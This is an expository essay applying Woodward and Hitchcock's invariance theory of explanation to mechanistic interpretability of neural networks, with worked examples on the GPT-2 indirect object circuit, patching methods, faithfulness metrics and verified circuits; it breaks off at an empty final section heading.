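# Invariance, stability and explanatory depth of neural network mechanisms

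## What does it mean for an explanation of a neural network to be invariant?

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Researchers typically identify a small set of components, describe what each does, and support this description with experiments in which altering the components changes the network's output. These experiments use particular prompts, one trained network and one set of measurement choices, but people who cite the results usually also want to know how the network would behave on untested inputs or after further training.

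An explanation relies on a general statement of how one quantity depends on others. Philosophers of science call that statement invariant to the extent that it stays true when those quantities change. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock built a theory of explanation on this idea around the turn of the century, using examples from physics, plant growth and econometrics. Machine learning researchers have since drawn on the theory. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, who study how to match a network to a simpler causal model, treat causal explanation in Woodward's sense as the paradigm for many purposes. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Buckner and Millière, 2024) reviews the field's techniques using his vocabulary.

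### Explanation without laws

Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, argue against the view that every successful explanation appeals to a law of nature. The best-known version of this view is Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, which treats an explanation as a deduction of the event from a law and a statement of the initial conditions. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, describes two problems. First, laws are usually taken to have no exceptions, but most generalizations in biology and economics have them, and biologists and economists still explain things. Second, some deductions meet Hempel's conditions and explain nothing. For example, if all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr Jones takes them, it follows that Mr Jones fails to get pregnant. The pills are irrelevant, because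 he would not have become pregnant without them either.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give an explanation this canonical form:

X1 = x1, …, Xn = xn

Y = g(X1, …, Xn)

therefore Y = y = g(x1, …, xn)

The capital letters are variables, which are properties that can take different values, such as a mass or whether a patient received a drug. The first line gives the causes' actual values. The second line is the explanatory generalization, which gives how Y depends on those causes. Their example is the height of a plant, Y = a1X1 + a2X2 + U, where X1 is the amount of water, X2 is the amount of fertilizer and U stands for unknown sources of error. Suppose each litre of water adds half a centimetre, each scoop of fertilizer adds two, and U is zero. A plant that received 40 litres and 3 scoops is then 26 cm tall. The equation also gives the height the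 plant would have reached under other conditions, such as 31 cm with ten more litres. It therefore answers what-if questions (Woodward's longer phrase is what-if-things-had-been-different questions), and on this theory answering them is what makes something an explanation.

Woodward considers only interventions, which are changes to X that affect Y only through X, because other changes can misleadingly suggest that Y depends on X. He gives four conditions for an intervention. In a drug trial, for example, the experimenter's assignment must change whether the patient gets the drug, and the claim being tested must imply that this change matters for recovery. The assignment must not influence recovery by another route, as it would if patients learned which group they were in and felt encouraged. It must also not be correlated with another cause of recovery, as it would be if the healthier patients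 ended up in the treatment group. Interventions can also show that a correlation isn't causal. A falling barometer reading is correlated with a coming storm, but the correlation disappears if an experimenter chooses the reading with a random number generator and nails the dial in place.

The definition uses causal words, so it cannot reduce causation to something simpler. Woodward accepts this but replies that an experimenter can check the four conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y, and that this is enough to make the notion useful.

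A testing intervention is one for which the generalization predicts a change in the outcome. Woodward's example of an accidental truth is that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. Read as a claim about what depends on what, this implies that a penny would turn into a dime on entering the pocket. Putting in a penny therefore tests the generalization, which fails, whereas putting in another dime would not test it. Hitchcock and Woodward require an explanatory generalization to hold under at least some testing interventions.

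That requirement replaces the old division of true generalizations into laws and accidents with a threshold of invariance and a continuum above it. The generalization about the coins falls below the threshold. The plant equation is above it, but Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, notes that it holds only for modest changes in water and fertilizer, and it fails if someone heats the plant to 1000°C. Coulomb's law of electric force also breaks down, at distances small enough for quantum effects to matter, so Woodward regards the difference between the law and the plant equation as one of degree. A generalization can explain within its range of invariance even when nobody knows exactly where the range ends. Explanations that rest on a wider range are deeper, though comparing ranges takes some care.

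Invariance is easy to confuse with holding across background conditions and with scope. Background conditions are the factors a generalization does not mention, and even an accidental generalization holds through many changes in them. A statement that certain coins are all dimes stays true whatever the weather in Paris, but this gives it no explanatory force. Scope is the range of systems a generalization describes correctly. Woodward notes that a generalization can correctly describe a great many systems and still fail when someone intervenes on any one of them.

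### Inside a transformer

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it.

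The components that read and add are attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and copies a transformed version of the information there. Its queries and keys determine the weights, and its values determine what it copies. MLPs process each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

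Every component adds its output to a shared stream, so a later component's input is the sum of the earlier outputs. We can therefore draw the model as a graph in which the nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that receives its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out some behaviour.

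### Indirect object identification

The most familiar circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It is old and concerns a tiny model by present standards, but researchers still test ideas on it, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The task is to finish a sentence that breaks off before a name, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The wrong answer that competes with it is the subject, "John". Over 100,000 such sentences GPT-2 small gave "Mary" the higher logit 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. (Its average probability for the right name was only 49%, since other words can also follow.)

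Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

1. Find the names that have occurred so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that occurs twice: John.
3. Output the name that is left: Mary.

They attribute the work to 26 attention heads of seven types.

| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and writes its position |
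| Previous Token | word after the first "John" | copies information about "John" to that word |
| Induction | second "John" | attends to the word after the first "John", which also signals the repetition and its place |
| S-Inhibition | last word | reads from the second "John" and turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | last word | attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
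| Negative Name Mover | last word | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | last word | moves the name if the ordinary Name Movers stop working |

The evidence for these roles varies. It is fairly direct for the three Name Movers. When Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They say they omitted some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. They also left the MLPs intact throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first layer does little harm, but removing all of these later MLPs leaves the model unable to do the task, so the whole account depends on working MLPs.

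### How researchers extract a circuit

Ablation means replacing a component's activation (its output on a given run) with something uninformative to see what depends on it. The crudest replacement is zero, which Wang and colleagues found noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. Setting a head to zero to remove the name it carries would then also disturb that constant, and the disturbance may itself change the output. Hitchcock and Woodward discuss a similar case in which someone waters a plant with a high-pressure hose and damages it. Instead of zero, Wang and colleagues used the average activation over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is repeated and keeps the rest.

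Patching uses a matched pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. In Hanna and colleagues' version of the task, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one edge the activation it had on the corrupted prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a component e as

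S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one, M_e the component's activation and Y the output measure. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean run and 2.9 after patching, the score is −0.6. Averaging over many prompts gives each edge an importance.

Doing this separately for 32,491 edges is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v it multiplies the change in u's output by the slope of the loss at v's input:

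(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and L is the output measure with its sign reversed. This linear approximation fails where the slope is flat at the clean prompt but a larger move would change the output. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same weakness. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Five points are enough in practice.

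The last step turns scores into a circuit. The researcher keeps the edges whose scores exceed a threshold, or adds edges greedily up to a chosen number, then prunes any that don't lie on a path from input to output. Hanna and colleagues aim for a circuit with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance. (Wang and colleagues had worked largely by hand, tracing backwards from the logits.) Méloux and colleagues point out that a circuit therefore depends on both the model and the procedure (the prompts, corruption, averaging and threshold).

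### Faithfulness and overlap

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour with everything else ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a ratio. With C for the circuit, G for the full model, ∅ for the model with every component ablated and m for the output measure,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

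The ratio f is 0 when the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated model and 1 when it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues report a logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small and a gap of 0.46 between model and circuit, so the circuit scores 3.10. If the fully ablated model scored 0, f would be 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. If it scored 0.5, f would be 2.60/3.06, or 0.85. The ratio can exceed 1 because a circuit may outperform the full model, for instance when it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

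A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the researcher ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking variations in the ablation method often change the score significantly. A statement that a circuit is "87% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the ablation method and the prompts.

To compare two circuits, researchers commonly use the Jaccard index:

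J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. If two circuits have 500 edges each and share 300, they have 700 distinct edges between them, so J is 300/700, or about 0.43. J is this low even though 60% of each circuit's edges also appear in the other.

Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both had high node overlap with reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. Neither overlap nor faithfulness measures invariance on its own. Faithfulness on one set of prompts shows only how well the circuit explains the model's behavior on those prompts, and a Jaccard index between two runs of the discovery procedure measures only how repeatable the procedure is. A procedure could return the same edges every time from one kind of prompt, and those edges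 could still misdescribe what the model does with another kind.

### Which part of a circuit claim is the generalization?

A subgraph is a list of edges, and the claim that goes with it is mostly that the output on this task hardly depends on the edges left out. The subgraph alone does not have the form Y = g(X1, …, Xn). Researchers supply the function g when they interpret the subgraph, by assigning an algorithm to it and roles to its heads.

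For the indirect object task, let X1 and X2 be the two names in the opening clause, X3 the name repeated in the main clause, and Y the name the model ranks higher. The algorithm then amounts to "Y is whichever of X1 and X2 differs from X3". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" is a testing intervention, because the predicted answer switches from "Mary" to "John". Changing both occurrences of "John" to "Tom" alters two variables but leaves the predicted answer at "Mary", so it is not a testing intervention. Changing "store" to "school" alters only the background, so a researcher who tried a thousand different places would learn something about background conditions but very little about g. The rule also gives no answer when a prompt repeats both names. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) later used such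 prompts to test the circuit.

Neural networks differ from plants in that anyone with the weights already has an exact g, the network's own arithmetic, which holds for every input and every altered activation. Geiger and colleagues note that in this sense all the low-level causal facts are known. Interpretability researchers give up that perfect invariance for a much shorter g that a person can use. The factors it omits become background conditions, and whether the shorter g holds may depend on them.

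Besides the rule for the whole task, the account includes generalizations about the network's internal parts, such as how the Name Movers' attention depends on the output of the S-Inhibition Heads. Testing these takes a different kind of intervention. When a researcher changes the prompt, every component responds through its ordinary connections, so the experiment tests how the answer depends on the input overall without showing which parts carry that dependence. Patching fixes one component's activation regardless of its inputs and tests whether later parts depend on it. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. Activations from sentences with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced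 less than 8% of that drop. This is good evidence that those heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and very little about which name it is.

An account can hold under one kind of change and fail under the other. The three-step rule could describe the model's answers correctly even if the account of the heads were wrong, and the roles assigned to the heads could be correct for these sentences but might not carry over to sentences of another shape. With all its heads intact, the circuit closely matches the full model. In their completeness test, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from both and compared them. The two stayed close when the set was chosen at random or consisted of one whole type of head, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

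Redundancy is part of the difficulty. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that intervening on components systematically misses causes when several similar ones are present, because removing any one of them changes little. Woodward set aside problems of overdetermination when he gave his account of invariance, but interpretability researchers cannot do the same when they study a language model with Backup Name Movers.

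## When is one causal explanation deeper than another?

Two generalizations can both hold under some interventions and still differ in how much they explain. Take a toy network with an input X and a gate Z, which scales the output:

Y = Z(2X + 3 max(0, X − 10))

The term max(0, X − 10) stays at zero until X reaches 10 and then rises with it. Suppose X is 4 and Z is 1, so that Y is 8. Here are three accounts of why Y is 8:

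- the linear rule, Y = 2X
- the piecewise rule, Y = 2X + 3 max(0, X − 10), which leaves out Z
- the full rule, which is the network's own formula

| X | Z | True Y | Linear rule | Piecewise rule | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | 1 | 30 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 15 |

Someone who kept the gate at 1 and never raised X above 10 could not tell these three rules apart. With the gate at 1, the linear rule holds up to X = 10 and the piecewise rule holds for every X. The full rule also holds when the gate changes, which makes it the deepest of the three on Hitchcock and Woodward's theory. A deeper rule can still make larger errors outside the conditions where it holds. At X = 12 and Z = 0.5, the piecewise rule is off by 15, while the shallower linear rule is off by 9.

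Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization, G′, can be more invariant than a rival, G, that explains the same outcome:

1. G′ is more accurate within the same range.
2. G′ holds over a wider range, which includes all of G's.
3. The two ranges overlap only partly or not at all, and G′ suits the actual case better.
4. G′ has no gaps around the actual value.
5. G′ is less sensitive to how someone sets a variable.
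6. G′ is less sensitive to background conditions.
7. G′ includes, as variables, conditions that G leaves in the background.

Other philosophers measure depth differently. Some measure it by unification, and *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019) measures it partly by how little the outcome itself would have changed.

### Accuracy and range

Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², relates the height of a drop in metres to the time it takes in seconds. Replacing 4.9 with a more exact figure for a particular place gives more accurate times for the same drops. Similarly, a circuit can be refined to match the full model more closely on the same prompts, with the same ablation. Average scores can mislead. If the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 5 on one and 1 on the other, the averages agree even though the circuit is off by 2 on both. Hitchcock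 and Woodward's criterion concerns the value under each intervention, so a researcher should compare the circuit with the model prompt by prompt.

Gains in accuracy and in range often come together. Newton's laws of motion are approximately true at low speeds. Special relativity is slightly more accurate there and also holds at speeds where Newton's laws fail. Woodward gives a similar example from chemistry. The ideal gas law, PV = RT for one mole, breaks down when the molecules take up much of the volume or attract one another strongly. The van der Waals equation has a constant for each of these effects:

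(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

A gas law that holds wherever the ideal gas law does, and also in some conditions where that law fails, gives a deeper explanation. Similarly, an account of the indirect object task would be deeper than the three-step rule if it kept the rule's correct answers and also covered prompts that repeat both names.

These cases are easy to compare because one range contains the other. Woodward points out that this test gives only a partial ordering, because in many pairs neither range contains the other. One account might hold for any two names in a single sentence pattern, and another for fifty patterns but only with common English names. Counting cases does not settle which is deeper. The conference abstract *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* argues that a generalization that survives one intervention also survives infinitely many almost identical ones, such as moving a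 gear stick with slightly different hand motions. Prompts can be counted, but the count depends on arbitrary choices, such as how many place names the researcher listed.

Woodward's answer is that each science treats some changes as more important than others. His example is the Phillips curve, the inverse relation between inflation and unemployment that economists observed in many Western countries. The economist Robert Lucas argued that it would break down if governments used it to lower unemployment, because people would come to expect the higher inflation and unemployment would return to its old level. Economists take that failure seriously because they want generalizations that survive changes in what people know. They care much less that brain surgery would also disrupt the curve. Interpretability researchers don't seem to have agreed on which changes matter most. For someone deciding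 whether to deploy a model, rewording the prompt is presumably a more important change than setting an attention head's output to zero, though researchers have often found zeroing a head easier to study.

When the ranges of two generalizations overlap only partly, Hitchcock and Woodward suggest preferring the one that is more accurate in the overlap, or the one with the actual value further inside its range. In the toy network with Z at 1, the rule Y = 5X − 30 is right for every X from 10 upwards, and the linear rule is right for every X up to 10. If X were actually 10, both would give Y = 20, but the linear rule would be right only about decreases in X, and the other rule only about increases. The piecewise rule is right about both, so it explains Y = 20 better than either of them.

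The same reasoning applies to prompt length. Suppose one circuit account holds for prompts of 10 to 30 tokens and another for prompts of 20 to 200. A 28-token prompt is near the edge of the first range, which is a reason to prefer the second account, unless the second is less accurate around that length.

### Gaps around the actual value

A range can also be defective because it has holes in it. Hitchcock and Woodward's example is a doctored version of Galileo's law, in the style of the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who was known for artificial concepts that fit all the evidence so far:

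h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

Here h₀ is the height from which the object actually fell, and h₁ to hₙ are other heights. At each of these heights the product is zero, so the formula agrees with Galileo's law. If a is rounded to 5 and these heights are 20, 45 and 80 metres, the formula correctly gives 2, 3 and 4 seconds. But for a drop of 21 metres the product is 1 × (−24) × (−59), or 1,416, and the formula gives about 17 seconds, when the right answer is about 2. For a drop of 19 metres the left side is negative, so the formula gives no answer.

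Changing the drop from 20 to 45 metres is a testing intervention, and the doctored law holds under it. Hitchcock and Woodward nevertheless say that this law does not explain the fall, because a function that oscillates wildly enough will give the right value at some points by coincidence. They therefore require a generalization to hold under all testing interventions within some neighbourhood of the actual values. They note that David Lewis's later theory of causation has a similar condition, which concerns how an effect would vary under "not-too-distant" alterations of its cause.

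A circuit runs the same risk if a researcher selects its edges to match the model on a fixed set of prompts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small image classifiers, where a neighbourhood has a plain meaning: all the images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount. They call a circuit C input-robust if, for every input z in the neighbourhood,

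‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the full network, the components outside C have fixed activations, and δ is a tolerance. They checked the condition with a verifier, a program that tries to prove a bound for a whole region. For this purpose they joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and asked the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

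Hadad and colleagues then ran a greedy search, which starts from the whole network and removes components one at a time as long as the circuit still matches the network. One version checked the match on sampled inputs, and the other required a proof that it held across the whole neighbourhood. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling held across the neighbourhood, depending on the dataset. The proof-based version reached 100% by construction, and its circuits were not much larger, averaging 15.8 neurons for handwritten digits compared with 12.6 for sampling. The proof-based search took about ten minutes per circuit, while sampling took a third of a second.

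A circuit fails if the difference exceeds δ on even one image, so these percentages measure how often gaps occur, not how large they are. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Neighbourhoods for discrete prompts

Every pixel of an image can be made slightly brighter, but no prompt lies halfway between "Mary" and "John". When values are discrete like this, each value on its own counts mathematically as a neighbourhood of itself. That neighbourhood contains no testing interventions, so the requirement would be empty. To apply it to prompts, a researcher has to say which prompts count as close.

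Closeness could be measured by the number of words that differ. But in the sentence about Mary and John, changing the place and changing the repeated name each alter one word, and only the name affects the predicted answer. It seems better to define closeness by the variables in the generalization. For the indirect object task, the neighbourhood could contain every prompt that differs from the actual one in a single name, with the new name taken from a stated list. The rule would then have to hold for the awkward names on the list as well as the common ones. This keeps the purpose of the requirement, which is to stop anyone from skipping over failures close to the actual case.

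This standard may be too strict. A rule that failed for one name in ten thousand would not meet it, but most researchers would still say the rule explained something. They could instead require success on nearly all of the list, though this goes beyond what Hitchcock and Woodward wrote. Hitchcock and Woodward allow a generalization to be approximately right about values, which is different from being right most of the time.

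Another candidate uses the vectors the network converts its tokens into. A researcher could move gradually from the vector for "Mary" to the vector for "John", but the vectors in between don't correspond to any word, and how the network processes them may have little bearing on how it processes real prompts.

Claims about a network's internal parts are different, because activations are continuous and can change by small amounts. Ordinary patching moves an activation from its clean value to its corrupted value in one jump, like changing the drop from 20 metres to 45. Scaling a head's output to 90% or 110% of its actual value would test nearby values more directly.

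Woodward raises a related problem about springs. Suppose the same law describes plastic and copper springs, but nobody can turn plastic into copper with the law holding at every step. He would then say that covering both materials gives the law wider scope but doesn't make it more invariant. The comparison with prompts is imperfect, since the same network can receive an English sentence and then a computer program without being rebuilt. Still, if a rule held for both but for nothing similar to either, its success on the program would not make up for its failure on inputs similar to the English sentence.

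### How the variable is set

Some generalizations hold or fail depending on how a variable got its value. The equation for plant height uses the total amount of water. If a gardener spreads 40 litres over the season, the equation may hold, but pouring it all on the plant on the last day will not make the plant much taller. Hitchcock and Woodward are willing to say either that the last-day watering is an intervention under which the equation fails or that it is not a proper intervention. Either way the equation is limited, and they suggest replacing total water with a separate variable for each week's water.

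*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes several ways to set a variable inside a network: setting a neuron to zero, replacing the computation of a group of units with an affine map (multiplication by fixed weights plus a constant), and copying in an activation from another run. The claim that "the output depends on this head" may be true for one of these interventions and false for another. The remedy from the plant example also works here. Wang and colleagues' finding that the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads mainly pass on a position lets us answer more what-if questions than "removing these heads lowers the score" does.

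Hadad and colleagues also tested whether circuits depend on the choice of replacement activations. They held the input fixed and let the components outside the circuit take any values they could reach on inputs from a given region. A circuit passed if its output stayed within the tolerance for all of those values.

Of the circuits found with zero patching, 38.0% to 58.0% passed, compared with 33.3% to 63.3% of those found with mean patching. Neither method was consistently better, so the results from these models give little support to the usual preference for averages over zeros. Certified circuits all passed, again by construction, and for handwritten digits they were slightly smaller on average (17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 and 19.2). At least for these small networks, the sensitivity therefore came from the search method, since less sensitive circuits of about the same size existed.

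### Turning background conditions into variables

Hitchcock and Woodward find a puzzle in the seemingly obvious idea that an explanation is deeper if it holds under more changes in background conditions, because holding under such changes does not make a generalization explanatory in the first place. Even the generalization about the coins in Clinton's pocket would still hold if the price of tea in China changed.

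Their answer is that a generalization is sensitive to a background condition when it has left out something on which the outcome depends. A less sensitive generalization has usually put that factor in. Galileo's law fails on Mars, where the coefficient is about 1.86 instead of 4.9 and a fall of 20 metres takes about 3.3 seconds instead of 2. Newton's laws imply, for drops that are short compared with the planet's radius,

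h = (GM / 2R²) t²

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass and R its radius. A change in the planet's mass is a background change for Galileo's law, but for Newton's it is an intervention on one of the variables. What looked like stability against the background turns out to be invariance of the ordinary kind. The price of tea earns neither law any credit, because the time of the fall does not depend on it.

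Their other example is the Hardy–Weinberg law in population genetics, which gives the frequencies of genotypes from the frequencies of the two versions of a gene. If one version has a frequency of 0.6, the three genotypes have frequencies of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. The law assumes random mating and no migration, mutation or differences in fitness. Geneticists have more complicated equations that include such factors as variables.

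Hitchcock and Woodward call this perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another. They reason that explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on, so a generalization that leaves out one of those factors explains it less completely. A deeper generalization can also explain why a shallower one holds. In the toy network, the piecewise rule is correct because the gate is at 1, and if the gate were at 0.5, the correct rule would give half as much. The full rule includes this effect of the gate, which the piecewise rule omits.

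Adding a proviso to a generalization does not make it deeper. "If Z = 1, then Y = 2X + 3 max(0, X − 10)" has no exceptions, but it doesn't specify Y when Z = 0.5. Hitchcock and Woodward make the same point about adding the earth's mass and radius to Galileo's law as conditions. Similarly, restricting a circuit claim to one sentence pattern may make it true without making it deeper.

Woodward borrows another example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. Someone could measure very exactly how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the pressure on the throttle. That relation would fail on a hill, in a headwind or after a change of spark plugs, and anyone who knew how the engine worked could explain why. A rule that relates a language model's prompts to its answers is limited in much the same way. The account of the indirect object circuit goes further by including the Backup Name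 Movers, but it still leaves out how the answer depends on the MLPs. An account that included this would be deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense.

Their solution to the puzzle may not cover every case, because a generalization can also avoid depending on background conditions by citing a cause very close to the outcome. For example, a transformer's logits are a fixed function of the residual stream after the last layer, whatever anyone does to the earlier heads. This generalization is extremely invariant, but it is useless to someone who wants to know why the model answered "Mary", because it doesn't describe how the answer depends on the names in the prompt. A wide range of invariance is therefore valuable only in a generalization whose variables are the ones people are asking about.

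### When accuracy and depth compete

These virtues can conflict. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine a theory of plant physiology that includes many more causes of growth than water and fertilizer, but predicts the height of a particular plant less exactly than the simple equation does. They see the same pattern in economics, where older descriptive studies of institutions are often accurate but shallow, while modern theories of industrial organization explain more but leave out the details of particular firms.

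Nancy Cartwright has argued that this is normal in physics. Physicists obtain the exponential law of radioactive decay fairly directly from experiments, but to derive such a law from Schrödinger's equation, they must idealize and drop small terms. The result can fit the data less well than the law obtained from experiments. Hitchcock and Woodward take no position on her view of physics but agree that the two demands can conflict.

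For the toy network, suppose a researcher discovers the form of the full rule but estimates its coefficients slightly wrongly:

Y = Z(2.1X + 2.8 max(0, X − 10))

For the actual case this gives 8.4, and the linear rule gives exactly 8. At X = 12 and Z = 0.5 it gives 15.4, close to the true 15, while the linear rule gives 24. The linear rule is better for someone who cares only about small values of X with the gate at 1, but the first rule, though slightly inaccurate, is better for understanding what Y depends on.

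The same choice comes up with circuits. Adding edges to a circuit may bring its output closer to the model's, but if nobody can say what the new edges do, they add no variable to the algorithm the researcher attributes to the circuit. A table of the model's logit differences on a thousand prompts would be even more accurate for those prompts, but it would not show what the differences depend on. A faithfulness score can measure the gain in accuracy in both cases, but not the lack of depth.

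### The threshold and the continuum

The three toy accounts differ in depth, but all of them explain something. Raising X from 4 to 5 is a testing intervention, and each account correctly predicts that Y becomes 10. Now suppose the network also contains a unit W that always equals 2X and sends its output nowhere. The generalization Y = W is right on the same inputs as Y = 2X, but if a researcher sets W to 20 while X is 4, Y stays at 8. No collection of inputs, however large, could reveal this difference, because W always equals 2X unless someone intervenes on W. An idle unit would explain nothing about Y even if it matched Y on every input. Researchers face this possibility whenever they can read information off a network's activations but have not tested whether the output depends on it.

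Falling below the threshold is therefore different from being low on the continuum. An account above the threshold can explain even if it is as crude as the plant equation. Matching the output more often does not bring an account below the threshold closer to explaining.

Hitchcock and Woodward vary slightly in where they set the threshold for an explanation. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, quote the condition from Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*: the generalization must be at least approximately true of the actual case, and it must correctly describe the result of some intervention that changes the outcome. The doctored law of free fall meets that condition because it is correct for a drop of 45 metres, but Hitchcock and Woodward reject it because it fails for nearby heights. The threshold must therefore include the neighbourhood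 requirement too. For prompts, this means that the minimum standard for an explanation depends partly on which prompts the researcher counts as close.

White and d'Avila Garcez apply the theory to a popular way of explaining automated decisions, which is to give a person one similar case that would have had a different outcome. For example, a bank's system refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and he learns that it would have accepted him at $35,000. They regard this as a shallow explanation at best. From this one case, Mr Jones can't tell whether the system ignores his salary until it reaches $35,000, or whether it would have accepted him at $34,000 if he had also enrolled on an MBA. They argue that he also needs an equation that holds for cases close to his own.

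Their method, CLEAR, fits such an equation to a system's outputs near one input and reports the equation's error. In one example, a network estimated a 0.26 probability that a person earned more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to "married" raised the estimate to 0.57, while the equation had predicted 0.61. A single patching result is like Mr Jones's single case because it gives the output for only one replacement value of one component. To get an equation to check, a researcher also needs results for several intermediate values and for some changes to other components.

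## Do rival measures of explanatory depth agree?

Hitchcock and Woodward's theory ranks the toy network's full rule above the other two because it holds under more interventions. The same reasoning ranks the complete list of the network's weights above the full rule. Suppose the network has 1,000 hidden units, each with an input weight, a threshold and an output weight, so the list has 3,000 numbers. Half of the units each contribute 0.004X, and the other half each contribute 0.006 max(0, X − 10). Together they produce the 2X and the 3 max(0, X − 10) in the formula, and the gate Z then scales the total.

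The list gives Y for every X and Z, as the formula does. It also gives Y under interventions that the formula doesn't cover, such as switching off a single unit in the first group. With X at 4 and Z at 1, that would lower Y from 8 to 7.984. The list therefore holds under every intervention that the formula does and under many others, which makes it the deepest account on Hitchcock and Woodward's criteria, even though few people would feel that its 3,000 numbers explained much.

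A lookup table is the opposite extreme. If X takes whole-number values from 0 to 20 and Z is 0, 0.5 or 1, the table has 63 rows. It has no entry for X = 4.5, so the formula has a wider range when X can take any value. But if the listed values are the only possible ones, the table and the formula can be used to answer the same questions about X and Z, so neither has the wider range.

Most rival theories of depth add a requirement that would break this tie or rank the weights lower, but they don't all add the same one.

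### Why the weights come out on top

Weslake (2010) makes the general version of this objection in *Explanatory Depth*. He wants to allow that sciences such as biology and thermodynamics can explain some things more deeply than fundamental physics does. He argues that they could never do so if depth were invariance, because the fundamental laws hold under every physically possible change.

Weslake discusses an example of Woodward's in which a gas expands into a larger volume at constant temperature. One could explain its new pressure by following about 6 × 10²³ molecules through all their collisions and adding up their impacts on the walls, or by using the ideal gas law. Woodward prefers the gas law because following the actual molecules doesn't show when the pressure would have been different. Weslake replies that physicists get this information by applying the microscopic laws to other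 starting positions, so the microscopic explanation "provides the resources to answer any possible w-question" (a what-if question).

His reply seems even stronger for a neural network, since anyone with the weights can run it on another input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that researchers have the exact weights but still don't understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a good explanation compresses what people have observed, but that not every compression explains, since a zip file may be no easier to understand than the original.

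Weslake also considers deducing the planets' later positions from Newton's laws, from Kepler's laws, or from the bare statement that whenever the planets start in this exact state, they end up in that one, which amounts to a one-row lookup table. All three deductions are valid, so if all three premises count as laws, Hempel's model cannot rank them. Adding a preference for laws that could explain more possible events gives the expected order, with Newton first and the bare statement last, but it also always makes fundamental physics the deepest science.

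Hitchcock and Woodward can accept much of this. As Weslake acknowledges, they never claimed that invariance was the only dimension of depth, and Woodward explicitly denies that it is. This protects their theory from refutation but leaves open what the other dimensions are.

### Can anyone count what-if questions?

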